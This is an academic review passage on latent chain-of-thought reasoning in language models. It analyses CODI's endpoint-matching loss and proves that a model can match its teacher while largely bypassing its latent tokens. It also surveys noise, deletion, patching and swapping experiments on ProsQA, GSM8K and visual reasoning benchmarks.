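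*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds a teacher, using the same network as both teacher and student. As the teacher, the network reads the question, writes out its reasoning and gives the answer. As the student, it reads the question, generates six latent tokens between two marker tokens, and gives the answer. In both cases "The answer is:" comes just before the answer, and the network predicts the first answer token from its state at the colon. Training pulls the student's state at the colon toward the teacher's. At the colon, the teacher can attend to the whole written solution, so a student that reproduces the teacher's state should have what it needs to answer.

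CODI works well on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. GPT-2 scored 44.1% when trained on written reasoning, 43.7% with CODI and 19.1% when trained to answer directly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.2 1B were 61.6%, 55.6% and 30.9%. The student uses eight positions for its reasoning, while written reasoning takes about 25. Much of the gain comes from matching the teacher, since GPT-2 scored 24.5% when Shen and colleagues removed that part of the loss.

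### What CODI's loss compares

CODI's full loss is a weighted sum of three terms. Two are ordinary prediction losses, one on the teacher's reasoning and answer and one on the student's answer. The third compares hidden states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|\,\text{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\right| .$$

Here $h^l$ is the state at the colon after layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means that the teacher's state is a fixed target in this term. The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences.

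The sum covers every layer, so CODI matches more than the final hidden state. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 768 numbers each in the residual stream, it compares 9,216 numbers per problem. Hidden states differ greatly in size between layers, so Shen and colleagues divide each layer's difference by the standard deviation of the teacher's states at that layer. Otherwise the layers with the largest numbers would dominate the sum.

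All of these states belong to one position, so the loss has no term for the states at the latent tokens, the question tokens or the words "The answer is". *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes both Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised.

How informative the target is also depends on which tokens the teacher used to produce it. Shen and colleagues delete the last step of the written reasoning from the training data, because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from that step to the colon without using the rest of the reasoning. When they left the step in, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

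They justify matching at the colon with an approximate derivation, in which written reasoning adds a shift to the colon's hidden state. The derivation omits softmax. With softmax the weights must sum to 1, so attention to the reasoning takes weight away from the other tokens. If a head would output $u$ without the reasoning, and it gives the reasoning tokens an attention mass of $\rho$ and an average value of $r$, then for the same query its output becomes

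$$(1-\rho)\,u + \rho\, r = u + \rho\,(r-u) .$$

There is still a shift, but it depends on $u$ as well as on the reasoning. Both versions of the argument explain why the teacher's target state differs from one computed without reasoning, but a student could produce the same shift from any tokens with suitable value vectors.

### Matching the target without the latent tokens

Proposition 17 of *MUX* turns this last point into a theorem. It describes the hidden state at an answer token as a single weighted average,

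$$h = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} a_i v_i + \sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}} a_b v_b ,$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of latent tokens and $\mathcal{B}$ the set of background positions, meaning the question tokens and the words that lead up to the answer. The attention mass on the latent tokens is $A = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} a_i$, and the target $h^\star$ is the teacher's state.

Suppose that some weighted average of the background values comes within $\varepsilon_0$ of the target. That is, there are shares $\lambda_b \ge 0$ that sum to 1, and $u = \sum_b \lambda_b v_b$ satisfies $\lVert u - h^\star\rVert \le \varepsilon_0$. Then for every $\eta$ between 0 and 1 there are attention weights with $A = \eta$ and

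$$\lVert h - h^\star \rVert \le \varepsilon_0 + C\eta, \qquad C = \lVert u \rVert + \max_{i \in \mathcal{K}} \lVert v_i \rVert .$$

To prove it, divide the mass $\eta$ equally among the latent tokens and give each background position the weight $(1-\eta)\lambda_b$. These weights are nonnegative and sum to $\eta + (1-\eta) = 1$. If $z$ is the plain average of the latent values, the output is $h = (1-\eta)u + \eta z$, and so

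$$h - h^\star = (u - h^\star) - \eta u + \eta z .$$

The three parts have lengths of at most $\varepsilon_0$, $\eta\lVert u\rVert$ and $\eta \max_i \lVert v_i\rVert$, which add up to the bound.

Since $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small, the error can be arbitrarily close to $\varepsilon_0$ while the latent tokens receive almost no attention. A small endpoint loss therefore does not guarantee a minimum attention mass on the latent tokens when the background can supply the target.

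For example, let the target be (1, 0), the background values (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the only latent value (0, 1). Weighting the two background values equally gives exactly (1, 0), so $\varepsilon_0 = 0$. If attention instead puts a mass of 0.05 on the latent token and 0.475 on each background position, the output is (0.95, 0.05), which is 0.071 from the target. The constant $C$ is $1 + 1 = 2$, so the bound is 0.1. With a mass of 0.005 on the latent token, the error drops to 0.007.

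Grouping the terms differently gives a tighter bound, $(1-\eta)\varepsilon_0 + \eta\lVert z - h^\star\rVert$, which equals the true error in this example. Adding a constant vector to all the values and the target changes $C$ but not this bound.

The same construction works with the two groups of tokens swapped. If the latent values can reproduce the target, there are attention weights that put nearly all the mass on the latent tokens and give the same loss.

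Proposition 17 relies on a tolerance for small errors and on a background that can produce a close enough match on its own. This source of ambiguity is separate from the null space, and it doesn't require any free directions. Few are guaranteed in CODI's case. *MUX* puts the length of a question in CODI's training set at about 55 tokens. With the latent tokens, the two markers and the answer prompt, the colon attends to about 67 tokens, so a GPT-2 head with 64-dimensional value vectors is guaranteed only two free directions.

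### The answer loss does not help

*MUX* notes that two routes leading to the same endpoint hidden state give the correct answer the same probability, so they have the same ordinary answer loss. Adding that loss to endpoint matching cannot distinguish between them. For an answer of several tokens, the same reasoning applies if the routes also produce the same hidden state at each position from which the model predicts a later token.

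Coconut's final training stage uses only the answer loss, which constrains the network even less. Many different final hidden states make the correct answer equally probable, and the network may be able to reach each of them by several routes.

Endpoint matching can still be useful despite these results. MUX's training method keeps it as an optional term alongside step-level matching, which trains each latent token toward its own piece of the teacher's reasoning. For step-level matching, *MUX* proves a conditional lower bound on attention to the latent tokens.

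### What matching every layer changes

A real network's hidden state is a sum of many heads' outputs over many layers, not a single average. The construction in Proposition 17 extends to this case under a much stronger assumption, that the background can supply what each layer should add rather than just one final vector. Within a layer, one can apply the construction to each head, and the errors add up. Across layers, earlier positions cannot attend to the colon, so changing the colon's attention leaves every other token's value vectors unchanged. If the layer's output at the colon stays close to the original, the next layer starts from nearly the same state.

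Because CODI's teacher and student are the same network, matching every layer also has a consequence that matching the last layer alone would not have. The question comes before the reasoning, so the question tokens have identical hidden states in both runs. If the colon's states match exactly going into a layer, the colon also has the same query in both runs, as well as the same key and value of its own. Apart from effects of position encoding, it then gives the same scores to the question tokens and to itself. In each head, let $u$ be the average value over this shared group. Let the teacher put mass $\rho$ on the tokens between the question and the colon, with average value $r$, and let the student put mass $\eta$ on its own tokens there, with average value $z$. If the layer has one head and its outputs match,

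$$\eta\,(z-u) = \rho\,(r-u), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \eta = \rho\,\frac{\lVert r-u\rVert}{\lVert z-u\rVert} .$$

If the written reasoning changed the teacher's output at all, the student must attend to something after the question, but matching the output does not determine how much. With $\rho = 0.3$, $\lVert r - u\rVert = 2$ and $\lVert z-u\rVert = 6$, an attention mass of 0.1 is enough.

With several heads, the equation holds only for their sum, so at least one head must attend to the later tokens. The argument also assumes that the feed-forward block does not turn two different attention outputs into the same state, and that the match is exact, which training never achieves. If the teacher were a separate network, the question tokens would have different value vectors in the two networks and the argument would fail.

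The biggest gap is that CODI does not match the states of the words "The answer is", which also come after the question. Attention could move information from the question to these words and then to the colon, so the student could satisfy the equation while its latent tokens contributed nothing.

### Information that travels in two hops

In practice, models do relay information through intermediate tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, blocking attention from the answer position to the question tokens in every text layer by setting those scores to minus infinity before the softmax. When the question came last in the prompt, accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%. In the early layers, attention had copied the question's content into the punctuation and other tokens between the question and the answer, and the answer position read it from them.

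This weakens the link between Proposition 17 and routing as defined here, which includes every hop. The proposition concerns only the attention mass at the answer position, and *MUX* counts "The answer is" as background. If the word "is" has copied information from the latent tokens, the colon can get that information from "is" without attending to them directly. The background may then be able to supply the target because it carries information from the latent tokens. Conversely, a latent token may have copied its content from the question, in which case attention to it is no sign of intermediate reasoning.

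### Can the network produce these weights?

In Proposition 17, the attention weights are chosen freely for one input. Bhardwaj and colleagues' objection that weights must come from queries and keys does not undermine this choice, because suitable keys can bring the weights at a single position arbitrarily close to any chosen distribution.

The restriction matters more across a dataset, because the best shares $\lambda_b$ differ from one problem to the next and one set of matrices has to produce them all. Every other position that attends to those tokens also uses the same keys. In CODI the teacher uses them too, so a change that helps the student bypass its latent tokens also changes the target. Proposition 17 therefore shows that an endpoint match on one input is compatible with very little attention to the latent tokens, but it does not construct a network that behaves this way on every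 problem.

### Does training find the bypass?

Whether training leads to such a network is a separate question. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a case in which training found a mixed route. They trained a small transformer, with three layers and two heads per layer, using a CODI-style loss on sequences of numbers from 0 to 49. In the simplest version the input is $x_1, x_2, x_3$, and the model must compute

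$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

and answer with $s_3$. All three inputs are visible to the answer position, so a direct route is available for each of them.

The trained model used a direct route only for $x_3$. Liang and Pan tested this by giving the model an input with the wrong $x_3$ and patching in activations from a run on the correct input. Patching the latent tokens never restored the correct answer, while patching the answer position after the second layer always did.

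The intermediate result $s_2$ reached the answer position through the latent tokens. When the experimenters blocked attention from the answer position to all six latent tokens and the two markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing uniformly among 50 numbers. Leaving only one of the first four latent tokens visible recovered most of the accuracy, but leaving only one marker visible did not.

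A single loss at one position thus led to two kinds of route within the same calculation. On tasks with four or more steps, the answer position still read the last input directly, but Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate results from the latent tokens.

A calculation for the single average in Proposition 17 suggests why the outcome can depend on where training starts. If the loss is $\tfrac12\lVert h - h^\star\rVert^2$ and $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ before the softmax, then

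$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_j}\,\tfrac12\lVert h-h^\star\rVert^2 = a_j\,(v_j - h)\cdot(h - h^\star) .$$

The derivative is zero once $h = h^\star$, so this loss stops changing the attention weights at that point, whatever the latent mass is. Before then, the factor $a_j$ scales each token's derivative by the attention the token already receives, so a latent token that starts with very little attention gains it slowly even if its value vector would help match $h^\star$.

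### When the background cannot supply the target

The proposition also assumes that some average of the background values comes close to the target. Direct answering gives a rough idea of how often the question alone is enough. Llama 3.2 1B solved 30.9% of GSM8K problems after training without reasoning, and the CODI version that Cui and colleagues tested still solved about 30% with its latent steps removed. CODI's 55.6% accuracy suggests that the latent tokens help on many other problems.

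These accuracies do not measure $\varepsilon_0$, however. A correct answer only requires the right token to score highest, which is much easier than reproducing the teacher's whole hidden state. An exact match is also unlikely because the averages that 60 background values can produce form a region of at most 59 dimensions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space. A vector from another run will usually lie outside this region, so its distance from the region is what matters.

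*MUX* does not treat this case, but the triangle inequality settles it. The set of all weighted averages of the background values is their convex hull. Let $D$ be the distance from the target to this hull, and let $M$ be the largest distance between any latent value and any background value. If the output lies within $\varepsilon$ of the target, the attention mass on the latent tokens satisfies

$$A \ge \frac{D - \varepsilon}{M} .$$

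For the proof, write the output as $h = (1-A)u + Az$, where $u$ is now the weighted average of the background values that the head actually uses and $z$ is the weighted average of the latent values. (If $A = 1$, any background average will do for $u$.) Then $h - u = A(z-u)$. The vector $z - u$ is itself an average of differences between latent and background values, so its length is at most $M$. Since $u$ lies in the hull,

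$$D \le \lVert h^\star - u\rVert \le \lVert h^\star - h\rVert + \lVert h-u\rVert \le \varepsilon + AM ,$$

and rearranging gives the result.

Suppose the value vectors are the same as before but the target is (0.5, 0.5). The hull of the background values (2, 0) and (0, 0) is the line segment between them, and the target lies $D = 0.5$ above it. The largest distance from the latent value (0, 1) to a background value is $M = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, so an exact match requires a latent mass of at least $0.5/2.24 \approx 0.22$. The true mass is 0.5, because only the latent token contributes to the second coordinate. The other 0.5 is split equally between (2, 0) and (0, 0).

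The bound is loose because $M$ includes distance along the segment, which does not help to reach the target. Measuring only in the direction from the nearest point of the hull to the target gives a tighter bound. Let $P$ be the furthest that any latent value extends beyond the hull in that direction. The same reasoning gives $A \ge (D-\varepsilon)/P$ when $P$ is positive. In the example $P = 1$, so the bound becomes 0.5, the true mass. If $P$ is zero or negative, no weights bring the output closer to the target than $D$.

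If we take $\varepsilon_0 = D$, Proposition 17 and the converse together show that the smallest error possible with latent mass $\eta$ lies between $D - \eta M$ and $D + C\eta$. This error therefore approaches $D$ as the latent mass goes to zero. A model with error below $D$ must be using its latent tokens directly, but a model with error above $D$ may hardly be using them.

The bound also holds on average, which matters because a training loss is a mean over many problems and can be small even when the error on some of them is large. The inequality is linear, so if $M$ is at least the largest such distance on any problem, the mean latent mass is at least the mean of $D$ minus the mean error, all divided by $M$.

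### Training can move the background values

The converse assumes fixed value vectors, but training changes them, and $D$ changes with them. In the example, replacing the background value (0, 0) with (0, 2/3) reduces $D$ to zero. Weights of 0.25 on (2, 0) and 0.75 on (0, 2/3) then give exactly (0.5, 0.5), with no attention to the latent token.

Endpoint matching pushes the values in this direction. For the squared-distance loss above, the gradient with respect to a value vector $v_j$ is $a_j(h - h^\star)$. If training could adjust the values individually, a gradient step would move each one in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to its attention weight. With weights of 0.475 on each background token and 0.05 on the latent token, each background value would move 9.5 times as far as the latent value. In a real network, the values come from shared matrices and cannot move independently,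 but the tokens that already receive the most attention still have the most influence on the update.

The target can also change during training, because the teacher and student share weights and every update changes both. The stop-gradient in CODI's loss only keeps the matching term from directly pulling the teacher toward the student. If the teacher came to rely less on its written reasoning, its state at the colon would be easier to reproduce from the question, and $D$ would shrink without any improvement in the student. The teacher's own prediction loss discourages this as long as the teacher needs the reasoning to answer correctly.

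How far $D$ can shrink depends on what the question tokens can compute. A question token's value vector in layer 10 reflects at most nine layers of computation, while a latent token's input has already passed through the whole network at least once. Hao and colleagues cite this extra depth as a benefit of feeding outputs back in. If a problem takes more successive steps than the layers can perform, the question tokens cannot hold the result under any weights, and $D$ stays large unless the result reaches the words "The answer is" from the latent tokens. If it does, the attention mass at the colon is low, but the information still passes through the latent tokens.

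Calculating $D$ requires the trained network's value vectors, and anyone who has the network can record its attention weights directly. To guarantee a minimum latent mass before training, developers would need an argument about the task, such as a proof that the network cannot compute the target from the question tokens alone in the available layers.

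## Do models trained on endpoints bypass their latent tokens?

Trained models sometimes bypass their latent tokens, and how much they do so depends mostly on the task. On one set of logic puzzles, several latent reasoning models answer almost as well after experimenters corrupt or delete the latent tokens. On grade-school arithmetic, the same models usually lose between 40% and 90% of their accuracy. On a small modular arithmetic task, a model that cannot attend to its latent tokens does little better than guessing.

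Proposition 17 shows only that some attention weights match the target without using the latent tokens, so it does not imply this pattern. The experiments start from trained networks, so researchers can change the latent tokens directly and see whether the answer changes.

### Adding noise to the latent tokens

Cui and colleagues compared Coconut and CODI with SIM-CoT and CoLaR, two methods that use forms of step-level matching. SIM-CoT adds to CODI a loss that is small only if a decoder can reconstruct each written step from the corresponding latent token. CoLaR averages the representations of every five consecutive tokens of written reasoning and trains the latent tokens to match those averages.

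They applied each method to GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on two tasks, GSM8K and ProsQA. ProsQA consists of puzzles about invented categories. A prompt might state that Eva is a zumpus, that every zumpus is a jompus, and so on through several more rules, then ask whether Eva is a gerpus or a boompus. The prompt also contains irrelevant rules. Every question has two options, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

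After a model finished its latent steps, the experimenters added random noise to the latent embeddings and let the model answer. For models that write out their reasoning, they added the noise to the last reasoning token before the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, without and with noise.

| Method | GSM8K, Llama | ProsQA, Llama | GSM8K, GPT-2 | ProsQA, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 → 20.6 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 34.1 → 3.8 | 97.8 → 89.0 |
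| CODI | 55.6 → 27.5 | 100 → 99.6 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 80.8 → 80.8 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 → 10.1 | 100 → 97.6 | 42.2 → 7.1 | 80.6 → 75.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 → 3.3 | 98.2 → 60.9 | 18.4 → 2.8 | 77.5 → 46.8 |
| Written reasoning | 61.7 → 0.03 | 90.6 → 0.4 | 43.6 → 0.08 | 81.0 → 0 |

Elsewhere in the same paper, the figure for GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA under noise is 97.8% rather than 89.0%.

The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in every coordinate. A typical noise vector is therefore about $100\sqrt{768} \approx 2{,}770$ long in GPT-2 and $100\sqrt{2048} \approx 4{,}530$ in Llama, while the latent embeddings have average lengths of 24 and 44. Noise a hundred times longer than the embeddings is far outside what the network normally processes. Both networks rescale each vector before computing its query, key and value, so a corrupted token need not dominate the others, but its content is almost entirely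 random.

Llama with Coconut scored 99.4% on ProsQA with and without the noise, so it did not need the information in its latent tokens. With noise this strong, a drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the model needed the information or that the noise disrupted the rest of the computation.

The noise seems to have caused a lot of disruption in the written-reasoning tests. It hit only one token and left the other written steps intact, yet Llama's accuracy on ProsQA fell to 0.4%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers at all. These figures are therefore a poor baseline for how much a model should depend on its reasoning.

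A better comparison for CODI on GSM8K is a model trained without reasoning steps. Under noise, Llama with CODI scored 27.5%, close to the 30.9% that Shen and colleagues obtained by training the same model to answer directly. The accuracy that remains under noise is roughly what the model can reach from the question alone. SIM-CoT started from almost the same accuracy as CODI but fell to 10.1%, so its answers depended more on the latent tokens or were easier to disrupt.

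### Changing the number of latent tokens

Cui and colleagues also varied how many latent steps a model took before answering. On GSM8K, accuracy generally rose with the number of steps. On ProsQA, accuracy hardly changed for Coconut, CODI or SIM-CoT, even with no latent steps. Without latent steps, CoLaR's accuracy fell to nearly zero on GSM8K and to about 50% on ProsQA.

This test avoids enormous vectors, but most of these models were trained only with a fixed number of latent steps, which is a problem when they are stopped early. Coconut was trained in stages, so it should write out the remaining steps when stopped early. Instead it often gave the final answer immediately, perhaps because the later stages had overwritten what it learned in the earlier ones.

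Attention weights in two worked examples fit the contrast between the tasks, though one example per task is weak evidence. When Coconut answered "gerpus" to a ProsQA question, the tokens with the highest attention were all in the question, except for one token that always receives the most attention whatever the content. When a model answered a GSM8K question about selling duck eggs, most of the tokens with the highest attention were latent tokens.

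### Deleting the latent tokens

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, deleted the latent tokens at test time and compared Coconut and CODI with two control models. The first control, pause-as-thought, follows Coconut's format and training stages but puts learned tokens in the latent positions instead of feeding hidden states back in, so it has extra positions to compute in but no recurrence. The second, Coconut with mixed stages, keeps the recurrence but draws training examples from other stages with probability 0.3. The table again gives percent accuracy before and after deletion.

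| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | GSM8K, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama | GSM8K, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 51.7 → 49.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 26.8 → 3.9 |

On ProsQA, deleting the latent tokens barely changed accuracy. GPT-2 trained with Coconut still scored 97.8% without them, well above the 79.0% of GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning. The model could therefore apply what it learned from Coconut's training to these puzzles without the latent tokens.

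On GSM8K, deleting the latent tokens cut the accuracy of GPT-2 trained with Coconut from 35.7% to 7.7%. Shen and colleagues reported 19.1% for GPT-2 trained to answer directly, so the Coconut model had not learned to answer well from the question alone. The accuracy of a separately trained model therefore shows how well a model can learn to answer from the question alone, but not how well a particular model will answer once its latent tokens are deleted.

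On GPT-2, Coconut with mixed stages improved from 30.8% to 39.1%, probably because its training mix includes examples with no latent tokens and the whole solution in words. The model can therefore write out its reasoning when the latent tokens are missing, and its result is close to the 41.9% of GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning. The improvement is thus little evidence of whether the model used its latent tokens when it had them.

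### Readable patterns in models without recurrence

Researchers had already found patterns in latent tokens that look like reasoning. Hao and colleagues let Coconut take a few latent steps on ProsQA, made it continue in words, and measured the probability of each category it might name next. With more latent steps, the model gave more probability to categories on the path to the answer. They interpreted this as a search that considers several paths at once and narrows them down.

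Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in pause-as-thought, which has no recurrence. Coconut with mixed stages has recurrence, but in GPT-2 it showed the opposite pattern, with probabilities that were high after the first steps and then declined. The pattern therefore depends more on the training schedule than on feeding hidden states back in. The total probability of all candidates also stayed close to that of the correct ones, which leaves little probability for competing paths.

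Cui and colleagues tested the search interpretation by sampling 100 written continuations after each latent step. The average number of different next steps rose from 18.8 after one latent step to 20.4 after two, then fell to 15.8 after five. A search that kept all its branches would have continued to add candidates. There were still more different next steps after latent steps than after written ones, where the average never exceeded 3.7.

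For arithmetic, the claim is that latent tokens work as a scratchpad. Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's latent tokens into words and found intermediate results from the written solution. Aswal and colleagues decoded intermediate results even more often from pause-as-thought in GPT-2. In every model, the match between the order of the latent tokens and the order of the solution steps worsened rapidly for later steps. In Llama, Coconut with mixed stages solved 51.7% of the problems but gave fewer readable intermediate results than an untrained model.

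These controls weaken the inference that a readable pattern reflects recurrent reasoning, but they do not show that latent tokens are unused. Pause-as-thought models can also compute at their extra positions, and the Llama version lost most of its GSM8K accuracy without them.

### Patching and graded use

Aswal and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the latent tokens influence an answer while they are present. They ran a model on one question and then on a partner question with a different answer, and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. To measure recovery, they compared the model's predictions with those of the first run:

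$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The effect is 1 if the patch fully restores the original predictions, 0 if it does nothing, and negative if it moves the predictions further from the originals.

On ProsQA, copying the question tokens' states restored much of the original answer, but copying the latent tokens' states restored none. On GSM8K in GPT-2, copying all the latent tokens together gave the strongest recovery for Coconut, its mixed-stage variant and CODI, even though the question tokens still belonged to the partner question. Copying individual latent tokens had only small effects.

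The same test gave a different result on Llama, where copying all the latent tokens restored a great deal for CODI but almost nothing for Coconut, although deleting them had cut Coconut's accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. Deletion tests whether the model can do without the tokens, while patching tests whether they hold enough about the question to override the information from the other tokens. Llama with Coconut may need the latent positions to be present but get most of the problem's content from elsewhere.

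Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions in which changing a latent token affects the loss most. In GPT-2 with Coconut, about 12 of 768 dimensions were enough to capture these directions on ProsQA, and about 127 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, removing these directions reduced accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, removing them had no effect, but multiplying them by large factors changed the answers of Coconut and pause-as-thought far more often than multiplying random directions did.

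They conclude that models use latent tokens to varying degrees, so asking whether a model uses or bypasses them is too crude. The GSM8K results support this well, since the size of the effect varies with the model and the intervention. The ProsQA results are weaker evidence, because amplifying a component up to a hundredfold shows that the answer position can still respond to the latent tokens, but not that it does so when the component is at its normal size.

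### A task on which the latent tokens carry the result

Liang and Pan's small CODI-style model is the clearest case of a model that uses its latent tokens, through which it receives the intermediate result $s_2$. On problems that the model otherwise answered correctly, accuracy fell to 3.8% when the answer position could not attend to these tokens or their markers.

How much accuracy recovered with a single position left visible depended on the position. Accuracy was 87% with only the first latent token visible, 97% with the second, 94% with the third and 80% with the fourth. It dropped to 47% with only the fifth, 28% with only the sixth, and under 5% with only one of the markers. So several latent tokens held $s_2$ in a usable form.

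In a second experiment, Liang and Pan avoided unnatural activations by using hidden states from real problems. They took pairs of problems with the same last input $x_3$ but different $s_2$, and replaced the hidden state at one position in the first problem with the state from the second. The model then gave the second problem's answer 80.1% of the time when they replaced the state at the first latent token, 71.5% at the second, and 0.5% at the fifth. Random noise can reduce accuracy, but it cannot show that the model produces the specific answer implied by the substituted value of $s_2$.

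The results of the two experiments seem to conflict for the later tokens, since the fifth can support 47% accuracy alone but has almost no effect when swapped. Redundancy would explain this, because when only the fifth token changes, the answer position can still read $s_2$ from the earlier tokens.

### Changing one latent step at a time

Redundancy also matters in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Li, Bai and colleagues replaced one latent state at a time with zeros, recomputed everything after it, and counted how often the final answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On GSM8K, this happened in about 10 to 20% of cases or more for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it mostly happened in less than 10%.

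Answers changed more often with Coconut than with CODI, and less often in stronger base models. Some steps mattered more than others, and in several models the middle steps mattered most. Five alternative interventions, including replacing a state with the average state and adding noise, produced a similar pattern across the steps. Because one step may duplicate information in others, the rates of changed answers probably understate how much the models depend on their latent tokens as a group.

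Li, Bai and colleagues also decoded an answer after each latent step and measured the share of questions answered correctly at any step so far. On CommonsenseQA, this share stopped growing after a few steps, while on GSM8K it often grew until the sixth. The share cannot fall as steps are added, and some of its growth may come from having more attempts.

Their measurements of influence between steps are also evidence against a simple chain. They changed one step and measured how much the predictions at each later step shifted. In models that write out their reasoning, most of the influence went from one step to the next. In latent models it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early step straight to the last.

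### Swapping latent tokens between questions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped models' reasoning between questions. They trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with Coconut's method and with written reasoning, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% with the latent tokens for the question it was answering and 61.0% with those from another question. With written reasoning, the same swap lowered its score from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across the four models, swapping latent tokens changed 8% to 23% of the answers, while swapping written reasoning changed 53% to 75%.

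Swapped tokens are closer than heavy noise to what the network normally processes, so this result is good evidence that the latent tokens held little that the models needed. However, the models had learned latent reasoning on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems similar to ProsQA, and answering exam questions may not require anything they learned there.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer the models by shifting hidden states in directions associated with harmlessness or a cheerful personality. With the two Llama models, shifting the hidden states of the written reasoning produced the intended change for at least half of a set of harmful requests, while shifting those of the latent tokens did so for at most 5%. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were closer, at 11.9% and 9.6%. These tests concern tone and refusal, so they are only indirect evidence about whether reasoning passes through the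 latent tokens.

### Latent tokens in visual reasoning

The evidence of bypassing is especially consistent in models that reason about images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied three such models, Monet, LVR and Mirage, in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*. The models' latent tokens are trained on targets derived from images or from a teacher's hidden states, so that the tokens might stand in for intermediate pictures.

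The first test compared the models' latent tokens across different images and questions. Tokens at the same position were nearly identical across inputs, and within a single answer they grew more alike from one step to the next. This happened as early as the second step in LVR and by the fifth in Monet. Tokens that point in nearly the same direction could still differ in some small but useful way, so similarity alone does not prove they are useless.

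A replacement test closes most of this gap. Monet replaced every latent token, for every input, with the same vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one visual search benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two others. If small differences between the tokens had mattered, erasing them should have lowered accuracy more. Most replacements made little difference in Mirage either, including noise with the same mean and spread as the real tokens. The exception was setting the tokens close to zero, which made one version of the model repeat itself.

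They also asked Monet 30 new questions about the image regions its latent tokens should describe. It answered 76.7% correctly with the image, but with the latent tokens and no image, it did worse than models that guessed from the question text.

Li, Chen and colleagues trained a model to describe the imagined changes to an image in words. Rewriting these descriptions to support a wrong conclusion lowered the model's accuracy on visual search from 85.9% to 22.5%. Comparing this drop with the Monet result overstates the difference, because the edited text argues for a wrong answer while a constant vector only removes information. Swapping in a latent token from another question, as Liang and Pan did, would be a fairer comparison.

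### When the question alone is enough

The studies agree most on tasks that a model can solve from the question. ProsQA accuracy is nearly the same whether the latent tokens are intact, noisy or missing, in both base models and with several training methods. The background tokens in the lower bound on latent attention can apparently supply the information needed for the answer, so the training loss does little to make the model use the latent tokens.

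Cui and colleagues suggest that repetitive patterns in ProsQA let models rely on surface cues. Their noise test does not establish that models do so, because a model could also work through the chain of rules while it processes the question. Liang and Pan found such reasoning in a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer, trained on modular arithmetic without latent tokens or written steps. Each intermediate result could be decoded at the next input number. The pattern was fragile, and a model with five layers showed little of it. But it means that a model can bypass its latent tokens and still reason step by step in the question tokens.

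Zhang and colleagues deliberately added surface cues to the training data. In one test, they arranged the MMLU training questions so that option C was correct about 75% of the time. After Coconut training, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on ordinary data. In another test, they used HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset that requires combining facts, and added passages that hinted at an answer without stating it. A model trained with these passages had nearly 100% accuracy when they favoured the right answer, 13% without them and nearly 0% when they favoured a wrong one. A model trained without them scored a little over 60% in every condition.

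In the HotpotQA test, misleading hints caused 20% of errors after the first pass through the training data, when the model still wrote out its reasoning. That share rose to nearly 100% from the second pass on, when latent tokens had begun to replace the written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to the latent tokens, but each pass also gave the model more practice with the hints, so the two causes are hard to separate. Still, the tests show that Coconut's training does not prevent a model from exploiting a cue in the question.

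### How hard the task is

Models rely more on their latent tokens as problems get harder, but only up to a point. GSM8K problems often need several calculations, and deleting the latent tokens usually lowers accuracy. When a model cannot get the answer from the question alone, though, the latent tokens may not supply it either.

Liang and Pan could adjust the difficulty of their arithmetic task through the modulus $m$, which determines how much information survives each multiplication. If the modulus is 50 and the multiplier is 10, only five results are possible, so most of the information about earlier numbers is lost. In general, a multiplier $x$ maps $d$ different results to the same value, where $d$ is the greatest common divisor of $x$ and $m$. If $m$ is prime, $d$ is always 1 and no step loses information.

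With modulus 50, 20 of the 49 possible multipliers preserve all the information and the other 29 discard some. On a long sequence, an average of about $20/29 \approx 0.7$ steps follow the last multiplier that discards information. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few numbers, which may explain why, on long problems, only the last one or two intermediate results can be decoded from the latent tokens.

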